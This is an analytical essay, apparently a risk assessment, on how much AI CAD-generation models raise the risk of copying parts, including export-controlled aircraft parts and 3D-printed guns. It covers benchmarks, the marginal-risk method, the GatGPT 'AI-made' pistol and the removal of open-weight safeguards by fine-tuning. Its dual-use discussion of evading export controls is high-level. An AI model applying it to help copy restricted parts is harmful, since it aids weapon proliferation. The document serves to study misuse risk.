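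Real scans are noisier than clean meshes, so Doris and colleagues also added noise to the surfaces. The score for CADFit, which combines program generation with numerical optimisation, fell by only 0.05. CADEvolve's score fell from 0.71 to 0.13. It converts the mesh into pictures before writing code, and a rough surface probably makes those pictures unlike the ones it was trained on. General-purpose models were about as accurate on photorealistic scenes as on plain renderings, but they were less accurate to begin with. Few researchers have tested these systems on photographs or scans of real objects, and worn or damaged parts would presumably be harder still.

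In Text2CAD-Bench, the description states every dimension, so the model doesn't have to measure anything. Results still worsen quickly as shapes become more complicated. Given descriptions of a part's appearance, GPT-5.2 had an average IoU of 0.59 on simple shapes and 0.23 on shapes with sweeps, lofts or freeform surfaces. The share of its programs that failed rose from 11% to 68%, even though Wang and colleagues let models retry up to three times with the error message. The IoU averages include only programs that worked, and counting failures as zero would reduce them to about 0.52 and 0.07.

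*CADWorld* tests agents' ability to operate software as much as their understanding of shapes. GPT-5.4 failed to save any file in more than a third of its tasks. The tasks also require an editable FreeCAD document with the right internal structure, so an accurate solid can fail. Giving agents a command line for 50 of the tasks left the best agents' success rates at around 15%, and the wrong document structure became the most common fault. That fault wouldn't matter to a copier who only needs a STEP file. But all seven agents also failed all 20 tasks that involved preparing machine-tool paths, running a structural simulation or producing a technical drawing. That is a small sample, but a workshop would need to do at least some of this work before it could make a part.

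### Newer models

Most of the benchmark scores above come from models that their developers have since replaced. For example, the table lists Claude Opus 4.7, which was followed by Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) describes that model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5.5 later took the lead on Parametric CAD Bench v3, according to an announcement that Chen and colleagues cite in their November 2026 paper.

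The models in BenchCAD and CADBENCH also had to answer in one attempt, without running their code. BenchCAD's maintainers have frozen that version and planned to add tools, feedback from running the program and several rounds of revision in BenchCAD 2.0. An agent working this way should do better than the May scores.

A more recent study, by Zou and colleagues in October 2026, tested GPT-6 Astra as an agent at its highest reasoning setting, on cases from engineering practice. Given six straight-on views and one angled view of a part, the model produced valid solids in all six cases. On average, the outlines of its parts overlapped those of the originals by between 0.88 and 0.99. These figures compare flat silhouettes, which don't show blind holes or internal channels, so they aren't comparable with the volume IoUs in the table. They do suggest that outer shape is becoming less of an obstacle.

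Engineering drawings were harder for the model, although they state the dimensions. It produced only valid solids in six of eight cases. Three of the eight involved parts that had to fit together, and only one of these sets could be assembled. In another, the parts overlapped, and the third had missing structures and some wrong dimensions. The model recovered ordinary holes and slots fairly well but struggled with nested pockets and thin walls.

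The researchers also gave GPT-6 Astra 11 finished B-reps and asked for editable models with a feature history. Someone who has a STEP file and wants to change the design would need the same conversion. The model produced a history every time, but only six results were sound enough to test further. The researchers then made ten dimension changes to each of the six by hand, and 52 of the 60 changes worked. Only four of the original 11 passed all ten, so a program can reproduce a shape and still break when edited.

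Models in general seem to be weak at fitting parts together. Deng, Ai and colleagues (2026) report in *IndustryForge-27B* that GPT-5.4 scored 3.85% on a test of CadQuery programs for assemblies. They also write that general-purpose models tend to get the shape right but the numbers wrong. Their own model, fine-tuned on about 52,000 CAD examples and released in October 2026, beat GPT-5.4 on all four of their CAD tests.

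### What IoU hides

An error in the numbers may hardly affect the IoU. The 100 × 100 × 10 mm plate would have a volume of 100,000 mm³ if it had no hole. A 10 mm hole removes 785.4 mm³, leaving 99,214.6. Suppose a model reconstructs the plate perfectly except that it makes the hole 10.2 mm wide. That hole removes 817.1 mm³, leaving 99,182.9. All of the copy lies inside the original, so the IoU is the smaller volume divided by the larger:

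99,182.9 ÷ 99,214.6 ≈ 0.9997

That is an excellent result by IoU alone, but *CADWorld* could still reject the copy because it checks properties such as dimensions in the saved file. The hole is for a locating pin, and engineers commonly give such holes an H7 tolerance, a standard grade that allows a 10 mm hole to measure between 10.000 and 10.015 mm. The copy's hole is 0.2 mm too wide, more than 13 times the permitted error, so the pin would rattle. A 9.8 mm hole would also give an IoU of about 0.9997, but the pin would not go in.

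IoU can also penalise a harmless error more than a serious one. If the model got the hole right but made the plate 10.5 mm thick, the IoU would fall to 0.952, even though an extra half a millimetre may not matter for a simple mounting plate. IoU weights every cubic millimetre equally, whereas a designer cares about a few surfaces where the part touches something else.

In practice, the software often cannot detect an error as small as the one in the hole. It usually estimates IoU by dividing space into cubes and counting how many each solid fills. Wang and colleagues use a grid of 256 cubes per side. If the 100 mm plate spans the grid, each cube is about 0.39 mm wide, but the edge of the oversized hole is only 0.1 mm out of place. The software would have to distinguish an IoU of 0.99998 from 1 to tell a 10.015 mm hole from a 10 mm one by volume.

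Some other scores are no stricter about dimensions. Doris and colleagues add a surface measure, which can reveal missing teeth or grooves that a volume score misses, but it accepts any point within 1% of the part's diagonal, or 1.4 mm for this plate. BenchCAD's questions about proportions allow an error of 5%, so a model could put the hole at 10.5 mm and still be marked correct.

Two newer benchmarks focus on whether parts work. *CAD-bench* includes gear trains and pairs of threaded parts that have to mate. *CADEngBench* (2026) tests whether a design responds properly when its parameters change and whether its parts join correctly. In August, it found that models struggled with precise assembly and with edits that affect a part's function.

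Such errors hinder a copier who has only a photograph more than one who has the original plate, because the photograph won't show that the hole is wrong. With the plate, the copier can check the hole with a bore gauge and then change 10.2 to 10.0 in the script.

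## What a matching shape leaves out, and how much time a model could save

A CadQuery script can have every dimension right and still contain nothing about the metal, its heat treatment or how smooth the hole should be. A workshop needs this information to make a working part, and finding it takes up much of a typical reverse-engineering project. A model that writes the script in minutes saves at most the time an engineer would have spent on CAD.

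### What a copied spring needs

Coil springs are a convenient example because a short formula links their shape and material to what they do. The stiffness of a spring, k, is the force that compresses it by one unit of length:

k = Gd⁴ ÷ (8D³n)

Here d is the wire's diameter, D is the coil diameter measured between the centres of the wire, and n is the number of coils free to move. G is the shear modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists twisting. It appears in the formula because compressing a coil spring mostly twists its wire.

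A steel spring with 2 mm wire, coils 20 mm across and eight free coils has a stiffness of about 2.47 N/mm, given a shear modulus of about 79,000 N/mm² for spring steel. If a model makes the wire 2.1 mm thick, or 5% too thick, the stiffness rises by about 22%, to about 3.00 N/mm, because stiffness is proportional to the fourth power of the wire diameter (1.05⁴ is about 1.22). In a pressure-relief valve, with the same compression, the copy would hold the valve shut until the pressure was about 22% too high. Yet if the coils follow the same path, the two springs have an IoU of about 0.91.

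A perfectly shaped copy can also be defective if it is made of the wrong material. A common stainless steel has a shear modulus of about 69,000 N/mm², so a copy in that steel would be about 13% less stiff than the original. Heat treatment barely changes the shear modulus, so a spring of unhardened steel would pass a gentle stiffness test but stay partly compressed after a hard squeeze. Scratches can start cracks, and manufacturers often blast springs with tiny metal beads to make cracking less likely. A STEP file of the finished shape normally doesn't record the hardness or the blasting.

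Someone with the original spring can find its stiffness using a few weights and a ruler, then correct the wire diameter. The spring's working life is much harder to measure. At ten compressions per second, a million take almost 28 hours, and a tester would want to break several springs.

A US Army handbook (2006) describes the whole job of copying a military spare part. It advises engineers to set tolerances by measuring at least two samples if possible, preferably new ones, because a single part shows one size and not the permitted range. Two parts from the same production batch may differ too little to show that range, and may even share a defect. A laboratory then determines the material's composition, hardness and heat treatment. The suggested sample for chemical analysis is a one-inch cube, which is more metal than many small parts contain. Analyzing plastics can take a month longer.

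Some features of the shape need interpretation. A hole with no apparent purpose may be there only because it helped the original manufacturer make the part, and the Army advises marking such a hole as optional on the drawing. An odd screw thread may be deliberate, because some manufacturers use unique threads to stop customers from fitting standard parts. A CAD model made from a scan would include both, with no indication of which matters.

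Finally, the engineers order prototypes and test them. The Army considers failure tests the most convincing evidence that a copy is equivalent to the original. These tests measure when an item fails under overload, fatigue, vibration or extreme temperature.

### Know-how that drawings leave out

Manufacturers know some things that they never put in a drawing or a test report. An experienced spring maker knows roughly how far a given wire will open up when it comes off the winding machine, and winds the coils a little tighter to compensate. Sociologists call this tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's definition of it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". A CAD program is explicit knowledge, which anyone can copy and send.

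In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded from the history of nuclear programmes and designers' recollections that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important but qualified sense. Building them again would partly resemble inventing them. According to an article in The Independent from the same period, some laboratory procedures are so specific that even experienced scientists need face-to-face teaching or long trial and error to learn them.

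Gilli and Gilli (2019) make a similar case about conventional weapons in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*. Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China was struggling to build fighters that could rival American ones, although it had far better access to foreign technology than Germany had. They argue that this is because weapons have become so complex that a country needs its own advanced industry before it can imitate them.

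In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority* (2019), they told the journalist Franz-Stefan Gady that stolen designs may be out of date or may omit how to produce a material. Tiny faults, such as impurities in a cast turbine blade or a slight change in the chemistry of a rubber seal, can be disastrous. Even a perfect part may corrode early because of the metal next to it. They said China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and had invested more than $20 billion over a decade, but its most advanced engine still exploded in ground tests.

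The lack of know-how delayed China by decades, but the country has since closed some of that gap. In 2021 it publicly flew J-20 stealth fighters with Chinese engines instead of Russian ones.

### Equipment that states have copied

In 1944, three American B-29 bombers landed in the Soviet Union after raids on Japan and Japanese-occupied Manchuria. Soviet engineers took one apart, and their copy, the Tu-4, flew in 1947. They had the aircraft's complete geometry, but American aluminium sheet was sized in fractions of an inch and Soviet sheet in millimetres, so they had to reconsider the thickness of many parts. They also used Soviet engines.

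China also copied an airframe more easily than an engine. According to Hackaday's *80 Years From Invention, China Is Struggling With Jet Engines* (2020), China agreed to build 200 Russian Su-27 fighters locally, stopped after 100 and then made an unlicensed version, the J-11. Its WS-10 engine may have started from a foreign engine China bought in the 1980s. Early versions fell well short of the Russian engine they were meant to match, even though Chinese engineers had real engines to study.

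Both countries in these cases already had large aircraft industries, so the cases do not clearly contradict Gilli and Gilli. Testimony published in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* attributes the improvement in Chinese weapons to better manufacturing combined with foreign technology, some of it obtained by espionage. If that is right, both foreign designs and a model that can reconstruct designs are most useful to a country that already has capable factories.

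Copying spare parts is also much easier than copying an aircraft. Iran bought American fighters before its 1979 revolution and kept them flying for decades, partly with parts it made itself. An air force in that position already has samples of the part, mechanics who know it, and an aircraft to test it in.

Andrea Gilli told Gady that 3D printing might help countries reproduce some components, because its files codify technical details and its machines are standardised. He didn't expect it to help with the most difficult ones.

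In May 2026 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published *Additive Manufacturing of Conventional Military Equipment*, Grand-Clément and Reinertsen's review of the military use of 3D printing. They found that armed forces and their suppliers mainly print parts, such as brackets, valve manifolds and fuel nozzles, rather than complete weapon systems. People they interviewed said that printing can cut the wait for a part from months to days. Printing is particularly useful when the original manufacturer no longer exists.

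A good file is only the first requirement. Someone also has to choose print settings such as temperature and speed, finish the printed part, heat-treat it if necessary and check it for hidden defects. Metal parts in particular are hard to certify because they vary with the machine, the raw material and the process. People with the skills for advanced work are also scarce. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen conclude that having the files and the machines doesn't automatically mean someone can make usable military equipment.

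The argument from know-how is strong for jet engines, but much weaker for cheap equipment whose users can tolerate failures. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli write that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. A drone has nobody on board, and Grand-Clément and Reinertsen report that the US Defense Department has relaxed its requirements for printed drone components. They also cite UNIDIR research in Myanmar, where armed groups have printed some structural parts for drones.

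### Agents that receive engineering feedback

AI models are also beginning to do some of the engineering beyond shape. In finite element analysis (FEA), software divides a solid into many small pieces and calculates how the whole will stretch, bend, buckle or vibrate. In *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, Son, Park and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the results of such analyses so that the agents could correct their designs.

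Each task starts with a written brief. One sample brief is for a steel baseplate that anchors a column to concrete. The plate must be 300 mm square and at least 20 mm thick, with four bolt holes. Under the specified load, the bending stress must not exceed 319.5 N/mm² and the plate must not bend by more than 1 mm.

The agent can begin with a plan that fixes the main dimensions and the surfaces where parts meet. It then writes a CadQuery program, exports a STEP file and can inspect the result in 21 rendered views, three of which show the inside. Once it submits the file, separate software runs the FEA and returns a list of the requirements the design failed. The agent revises its program and submits again.

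Son and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each on 50 briefs at two reasoning settings. None of the 400 first attempts met every requirement in its brief. After one round of feedback, one of the 400 revised designs did.

GPT-5.5 met more of the requirements when it got more feedback. In a run with two attempts at each brief, it met an average of 38.8%. In the longest run, which allowed up to ten attempts and took an average of 68 minutes per brief, it met an average of 60.5% and fully satisfied 9 of the 50 briefs.

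The agent did real engineering in some of those nine successes, such as turning a steel column that was too slender into a braced box with four uprights. In three others, the physics was already mostly right, and the decisive change was adding labels that the checking software needed to find values such as the mass.

Son and colleagues ran each test only once because of the cost, so they give no margins of error. They advise against using the designs for regulated, safety-critical or manufactured parts without independent engineering review, simulation checks and the relevant certification. They also list dual use of automated mechanical design as a risk. Stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested and would probably need fewer attempts.

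The briefs also give the loads, the material and its strength, which a copier often doesn't know. FEA can show whether a steel baseplate would survive a given load, but not which steel the original designer chose or what load the original plate carries.

But someone who does know the load may not need an exact copy. A thicker plate in a cheaper steel might do the same job, and an agent that designs to requirements could produce one without data from the original. This kind of feedback may therefore be more useful for designing substitutes than for copying.

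### Estimating the time saved

If a model speeds up only the CAD work, the rest of the project takes as long as before. The overall speed-up is

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

where p is the share of the original time spent on CAD and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law.

Suppose a model makes CAD work ten times faster. If CAD was 20% of a 100-hour project, the overall speed-up S is 1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.02), or 1.22, and the project now takes 82 hours. If CAD was 60%, S is 2.17 and the project takes 46 hours. Both shares are illustrative. Even if the model did the CAD work instantly, S would be only 1.25 in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

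Published figures for real projects are scarce. The Army handbook's cost-estimating form lists typical hours for each task, which add up to 133.5 for a single mechanical part. Drawings detailed enough for another manufacturer to work from take 16 of these hours, or 12%. Reviewing or developing the tests takes 40 hours, and taking the item apart and comparing it with its documents takes 24. The total leaves out laboratory analysis, special tooling and making the prototypes, so the true share for drawings is lower.

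The share rises when there are more parts to draw. Suppose an assembly has ten parts, and each needs measuring, drawing and a check that a workshop can make it. If the hours for everything else stay the same, the total is 403.5 hours and the drawings take 40% of it.

These hours are also old, and most come from a 1985–87 trial programme that led to the first edition, the *U.S. Army Reverse Engineering Handbook* (1987). Digital Engineering's *NextEngine 3D Scanner Reverse Engineers Classic Bugatti Part* describes a job with newer tools that took an hour and a half, including 35 minutes of scanning and 45 minutes of modelling. Modelling took half the time, but that total covers only the work up to a finished CAD model.

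| Project | Share spent on CAD (p) | Overall speed-up if s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative low share | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| Illustrative high share | 0.60 | 2.17 |
| One mechanical part, US Army hours | 0.12 | 1.12 |
| Ten-part assembly, calculated from US Army hours | 0.40 | 1.55 |
| Bugatti part, up to the CAD model only | 0.50 | 1.82 |

The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and it may be too high for work that a professional still has to check. If an engineer spent four hours checking and correcting drawings that used to take 16, s would be at most 4, and the overall speed-up for the Army's single part would then be 1.10.

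The formula also assumes that the person could have done the CAD work anyway. Someone who can't use CAD gains more from a model, because they would otherwise be stuck at that step unless they paid someone else to do it. *Reverse Engineering Cost to CAD*, a guide from Cadmore, a company that does this work, gives a usual price of $300 to $800 for a part intended for 3D printing, and up to $1,500 for a complex part that a factory will mould or machine.

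### Where modelling is most of the work

Modelling is likely to be the slowest step in copying a part when its shape is complicated but its function is undemanding. Covers, air ducts, handles and instrument housings are often like this. Almost any suitable plastic or metal will do, and a quick trial shows whether the part fits.

Older tools have already made such work much faster. The scanner manufacturer Artec 3D reports that measuring a three-metre spare part for construction machinery by hand and drawing it in CAD took 80 hours, compared with 11 hours using a scanner. The figures come from an advertisement, but they suggest that much of the possible saving doesn't depend on AI models that write code. Fraunhofer IPK's *Reverse Engineering with 3D Scanning* describes another system, which automatically converts scans into parametric models with a full design history.

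An AI model saves little time on a very simple part because the part needs little CAD work. An engineer can write the script for a coil spring in minutes from a handful of measurements, but finding out its alloy, hardness and working life can take weeks. Turbine blades take longer to model in CAD, but learning to cast and test them takes far more work. For many safety-certified parts, the evidence needed for approval also usually takes much more work than the drawings.

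Export-controlled parts range from simple brackets to turbine blades. A cover or bracket for a military aircraft may be no harder to make than a civilian one, and an AI model could save a large fraction of the time needed to copy it. An air force that needs hundreds of different spares would save that time on every design. Copying the hottest parts of the same aircraft's engine takes years, so faster CAD would make little difference.

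## How the risk compares with that of open-source CAD tools

An engineer who knows FreeCAD can copy a bracket without paying for any software. BenchCAD relies on this sort of comparison when it denies, in its ethics statement, that the benchmark adds harm beyond the existing open-source CAD ecosystem. Applied to the models themselves, the comparison leaves out how much they reduce the skill and effort needed to copy a part. They write programs for CadQuery and FreeCAD, so they can't produce any shape that a person using the same software couldn't, but many people who would never learn to model a pump housing could photograph one and ask for a CAD file.

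### Marginal risk analysis

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for making such comparisons. They designed it for open-weight models, and measured the added risk against older technology, closed models or some other stated reference point. The method has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who might misuse the technology, how, and with what resources.
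2. Establish how much risk exists without the technology.
3. Establish which technical and legal defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the technology adds to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could strengthen the defences in response.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

When they checked seven published analyses of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, they found that six were incomplete.

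One of their examples resembles the CAD problem. People used Photoshop to make sexual images of others without consent long before AI models could generate pictures. Kapoor and colleagues still judged the models' marginal risk considerable, because people with no editing skill could now make such images and could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new models too.

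The Photoshop case probably overstates the risk from CAD, though. Unlike a fake image, which does damage as soon as someone shares it, a CAD file does none until someone makes the part.

The answer also depends on the baseline, the situation with which the new technology is compared. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical cases and expert advice to estimate every part of a scenario without language models, then estimates what the models change. AI companies are less consistent in their choice of baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that the frameworks are most useful for models that are more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". But GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that some companies may relax their safeguards if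 a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

Comparing each model only with its predecessors can hide a large total change. Suppose a beginner needs 20 hours to make a CAD file with ordinary tools, and each of five successive models cuts the remaining time by a fifth. No single release saves more than 4 hours, but after the fifth the job takes about 6.6 hours. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that every model can look safe in this way while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this pattern a "boiling frog" dynamic. A fair test of CAD-generating models should therefore compare each one with what people can do without any such model.

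### Four ways to get a CAD file without an AI model

The table covers a moderately complex part, such as a pump cover. The drafter's prices come from the reverse-engineering company Cadmore, and the other entries are rough estimates.

| Method | Skill needed | Time | Money | What a model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeCAD, OpenSCAD or CadQuery by hand | Measuring, plus CAD or programming | Hours, after weeks of learning | Software is free | Supplies much of the CAD skill |
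| Commercial scan-to-CAD software | Scanning and some CAD | Hours | Often thousands of dollars, plus a scanner | May replace the software but not the scanner |
| Hired drafter | Explaining what is needed | Usually days | $300 to $1,500 | Saves the fee and the wait, and removes a person who could refuse |
| Design file already online | Finding a file and judging its quality | Minutes to hours | Often free | Very little, unless the file needs changing |

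OpenSCAD is another open-source program in which users describe solids in a script. For someone who already knows one of these free programs, an AI model may be no faster. *CADWorld* compares six FreeCAD tasks that both a person and an agent completed. The people took between 34 and 147 seconds, while the fastest successful agents took between 83 and 215. These were small tasks, and the comparison leaves out the many that agents failed. In tests by Zou and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra took between 9 and 221 minutes to turn pictures of a part into a CAD model. An engineer might well need that long, but could do other work while the AI ran.

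Beginners have more to gain. *Generative AI for CAD Automation* (2025) describes a language model that wrote FreeCAD scripts from text. The model produced a plate with four holes in 28 seconds and a hinge in 54, including two rounds of corrections. *PR-CAD* (2026) presents a system that refines a design in conversation with the user. In its user study, novices succeeded 81% of the time, while experts succeeded every time and took about 11 minutes on average. The novices also did better than experts using older text-to-CAD methods. But that comparison is between AI systems, so it doesn't show how the same novices would have managed with FreeCAD and a few tutorials.

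A beginner also has to pick a model and notice when its answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and agent software on the same task, a clevis connector, which is a U-shaped fitting that takes a pin. Claude Opus 5 got a perfect score, and 11 of the others scored below half. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.615 with one agent program and 0.252 with another. The test covered only one part, but the differences are large. An engineer with callipers would soon find the mistakes, but a beginner might send the file straight to a workshop.

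Commercial scan-to-CAD software fits exact planes, cylinders and curved surfaces to a scan, and an operator usually decides which surface goes where. A company that owns such software already has much of what a model offers. Specialised models are most accurate when they start from a clean mesh, so they compete directly with this software and could save a small workshop the licence fee.

A drafter gives an unskilled client almost everything a model would, and normally checks the dimensions too. The fee is unlikely to stop anyone who can afford to have the part machined. But a drafter can ask what the part is for, turn down the job and remember the client. If the part is export-controlled, sending its measurements to a drafter abroad may itself require a licence. Running a model on the client's own computer removes the drafter from the process, which could matter more than the few hundred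 dollars saved.

A model adds very little when a good file is already online, as with handguns. In Reason's *3D-Printed Guns Are Getting Good* (2026), a reporter built a working, unregistered handgun in less than two hours. A model makes more difference for parts whose files few people have published, such as a discontinued valve cover or a particular bracket in a military aircraft. For many of these parts, though, someone still has to obtain an original to measure.

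### A skilled organisation

Suppose an engineering company working for an air force under sanctions has an export-controlled bracket, a materials laboratory and machine tools, and wants to make more brackets. Companies like this existed long before CAD-generating models, and they helped Iran keep its American-made fighters flying. Export controls can keep drawings and new parts from reaching the company, but they can't stop it from measuring a part it already has.

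A model would mainly save the company drafting time. By the time-saving formula, that might raise its output by about a tenth for a typical mechanical part, and by more for covers and ducts.

A hosted model's provider could refuse to help, but the company could go back to its own designers or run an open-weight model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because these models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. This company would be one of those groups.

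The main uncertainty is how short of designers the company is. If it has plenty of machinists but only two people who can use CAD, its projects may spend months waiting for those two, and a model could speed it up far more than the formula suggests. Research on AI and productivity helps little here because the results depend heavily on who does the work. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), a randomised trial on digital products, found that product managers saved time only on the easier tasks, while professional designers saved time only on the hardest one.

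### An unskilled person

Suppose someone with no CAD training wants a single part. It could be a restricted part, such as a gun component for a person who is legally barred from owning a gun, or an uncertified one, such as a cheap copy of a bracket for the person's own light aircraft.

Without a model, this person can look for a file, pay a drafter, spend weeks learning CAD or give up. A workshop may also ask questions, and an aircraft mechanic should reject a part with no papers. Some US states are trying to add further obstacles for guns. California sued a company over its online gun files in February 2026, and the company countersued on free-speech grounds (Bloomberg Government, *Bonta ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge*, 2026). New York has passed a law meant to make 3D printers block the printing of guns, the first of its kind according to *‘It’s not going to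 work’* (Lieb, 2026).

A model could give this person a file they wouldn't otherwise have. But someone who couldn't have drawn a coil spring probably also can't tell whether its wire is the right alloy.

That ignorance limits the harm from copying a restricted part, because a bad copy may not work, but it is the main danger in copying an aircraft bracket. Better models might lead more people to try making such a bracket.

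A provider's refusal would also affect this person more than it would the engineering company, because the alternatives take more effort. But a provider can rarely tell from a request to copy a bracket whether the bracket belongs on a tractor or an aeroplane.

The argument that open-source CAD already makes all this possible is therefore fairly strong for skilled companies but weak for beginners. Most of the evidence is benchmark scores and demonstrations, so it is unknown how many beginners would end up with a working part.

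### Why open-source licences can't keep anyone out

The developers of FreeCAD, OpenSCAD and CadQuery can do little about misuse. FreeCAD uses the GNU Lesser General Public License, OpenSCAD the GNU General Public License and CadQuery the Apache License 2.0, all of which let people use the software for any purpose.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, accepts no licence that discriminates against people or groups, or that bars the software from a field of use. A CAD library with the condition "not for weapons" would not qualify. The Free Software Foundation classifies even the JSON licence as non-free, because it says that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil". If CadQuery's developers did add a restriction to their next version, anyone could keep using the current one.

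Users of open-source CAD tools must obey export law, but the tools can't check whether they do. When CadQuery cuts a 22 mm hole in a plate, for example, it receives the hole's diameter and position but no information about where the plate will go.

A hosted model receives more information than an open-source CAD tool does, because users describe what they want in ordinary language, upload pictures and often explain the purpose. The request also passes through the provider's computers, where the provider can refuse it or close the account. Whatever risk a hosted model adds, it also adds a point of control that open-source CAD never had.

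However well a provider's filters work, refusing a request can only remove the help the model would have given, because the user can still turn to FreeCAD. A provider could reduce the risk below its level before the model was available only by catching people who would otherwise have worked unnoticed in FreeCAD. That might happen occasionally, since people do ask chatbots incriminating questions, but it isn't a reliable safeguard. Kapoor and colleagues also caution against assuming that closed models are safe just because their providers can restrict them.

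Open-weight models have no such control point. Unlike open-source licences, their licences can forbid particular uses, but the developer can't see who breaks the rules. Tse and colleagues explain that users can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning and share the altered model, and that the developer can't withdraw downloaded copies. The largest models need expensive computers, which limits who can run them, but this limit hardly applies to specialised CAD models. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with two billion parameters takes up about 4 GB, which fits on many laptops.

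### GatGPT and the WASP pistol

A provider may also not want to refuse. In October 2026, the American gun-rights activist Cody Wilson presented the WASP, a 3D-printed pistol that he called the first AI-made gun. Wilson became known in 2013 for the Liberator, the first 3D-printed gun. The WASP's design came from GatGPT, a system trained on files from DEFCAD, an online library of guns and gun parts that Wilson founded.

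GatGPT began in 2023 as a chatbot. The OECD's *Defense Distributed Launches 'GatGPT', an Unfiltered Firearms-Focused AI Chatbot* listed it as a hazard because Wilson's organisation had left out the usual safety filters, but recorded no harm at the time. Wilson discussed an early version on The Weekly Reload Podcast, whose host noted that it shared some of other chatbots' accuracy problems.

Wilson now claims more for the system than for the pistol. Landymore (2026) reports in *We Regret to Inform You That "GatGPT" Is Exactly What It Sounds* that Wilson told The Verge the achievement was "an AI that can generate guns". Wilson also said that the design came from plain conversations with GatGPT and that anyone else could do the same. Justin Wagner of Everytown, a gun-safety group, replied that Wilson "wants to lower the barrier to entry" for everyone, including people who couldn't pass a background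 check, and called that dangerous.

A Verge journalist watched a test of the pistol in Austin, Texas. It misfired once and then fired twice, according to Life.ru's Russian summary, *Американец распечатал на 3D-принтере стреляющий пистолет, созданный нейросетью* (2026). *Notorious 3D-Printed Gun Activist Debuts 'AI That Can Generate Guns'* (Hawking, 2026) reports that The Verge also consulted a firearms historian, who pointed out one feature that the AI seemed to have left unfinished for no apparent reason.

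The test shows that the pistol can fire, but provides much less evidence of what GatGPT contributed. Life.ru reports that Wilson's team asked the system for a new design based on an existing one, and that a person approved the plan before the system helped with the details. The Verge found that the result closely resembled the Liberator, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gun-rights activist unveils world's first 'AI-made' 3D-printed firearm*. Wilson's team could probably have designed a similar pistol without AI, as Wilson had done 13 years earlier.

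Wilson and Wagner disagree about whether the system is a good thing, but both talk as if it will help people who know nothing about guns. The demonstration can't show whether it will, because Wilson has worked with printed guns for over a decade and, unlike a beginner, knows which starting design to choose, which suggestions to reject and what to check after a misfire. The reports also don't include the number of failed designs that came before this one. A beginner can already download a tested gun design from DEFCAD, so GatGPT should be compared with those existing files, and an untested new design could easily be the worse choice.

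The episode is better evidence about providers. An organisation that wanted to offer an unfiltered design model trained one on its own library, and the safeguards at larger AI companies didn't prevent it.

### A trial with beginners

Biologists have already run the kind of experiment that would measure how much AI models help novices. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks, with no instruction beyond safety training and a four-hour course on using AI models. All of them had the internet, and the researchers randomly chose 77 to also have access to leading AI models without safety classifiers. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

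On the main measure, 5.2% of participants in the AI group completed all three central tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The difference was not significant, but the AI group got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a very different result for on-screen biology problems, where novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Someone copying a part designs it on a screen but has to measure, make and fit it by hand, so a CAD trial would have to score the file and the finished part separately.

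Such a trial could use harmless parts: the plate with a 10 mm pin hole, a coil spring and a pump cover. Each participant would get the original parts, callipers, a scanner and a computer with FreeCAD and CadQuery. Both groups would have internet access, one with AI tools blocked and the other with current CAD-generating agents. A workshop would make what each participant's file and notes specified, including the material, without correcting mistakes. Inspectors who didn't know which group each part came from would check whether the pin fitted, whether the spring's stiffness was within 10% of the original's and whether the cover sealed.

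The researchers should also record intermediate steps, such as taking correct measurements, writing a program that runs and choosing a suitable material. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, so few people finished that much of what the team learned came from such steps. The team had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the central tasks, about three times the share who did. As a result, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

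A CAD trial could run into the same problem. If 30% of beginners made a working part without AI and 50% did with it, a trial would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 5% and 10%, it would need about 435 in each group for the same chance. A small pilot would show which pair of rates is more realistic and whether the parts are too hard or too easy.

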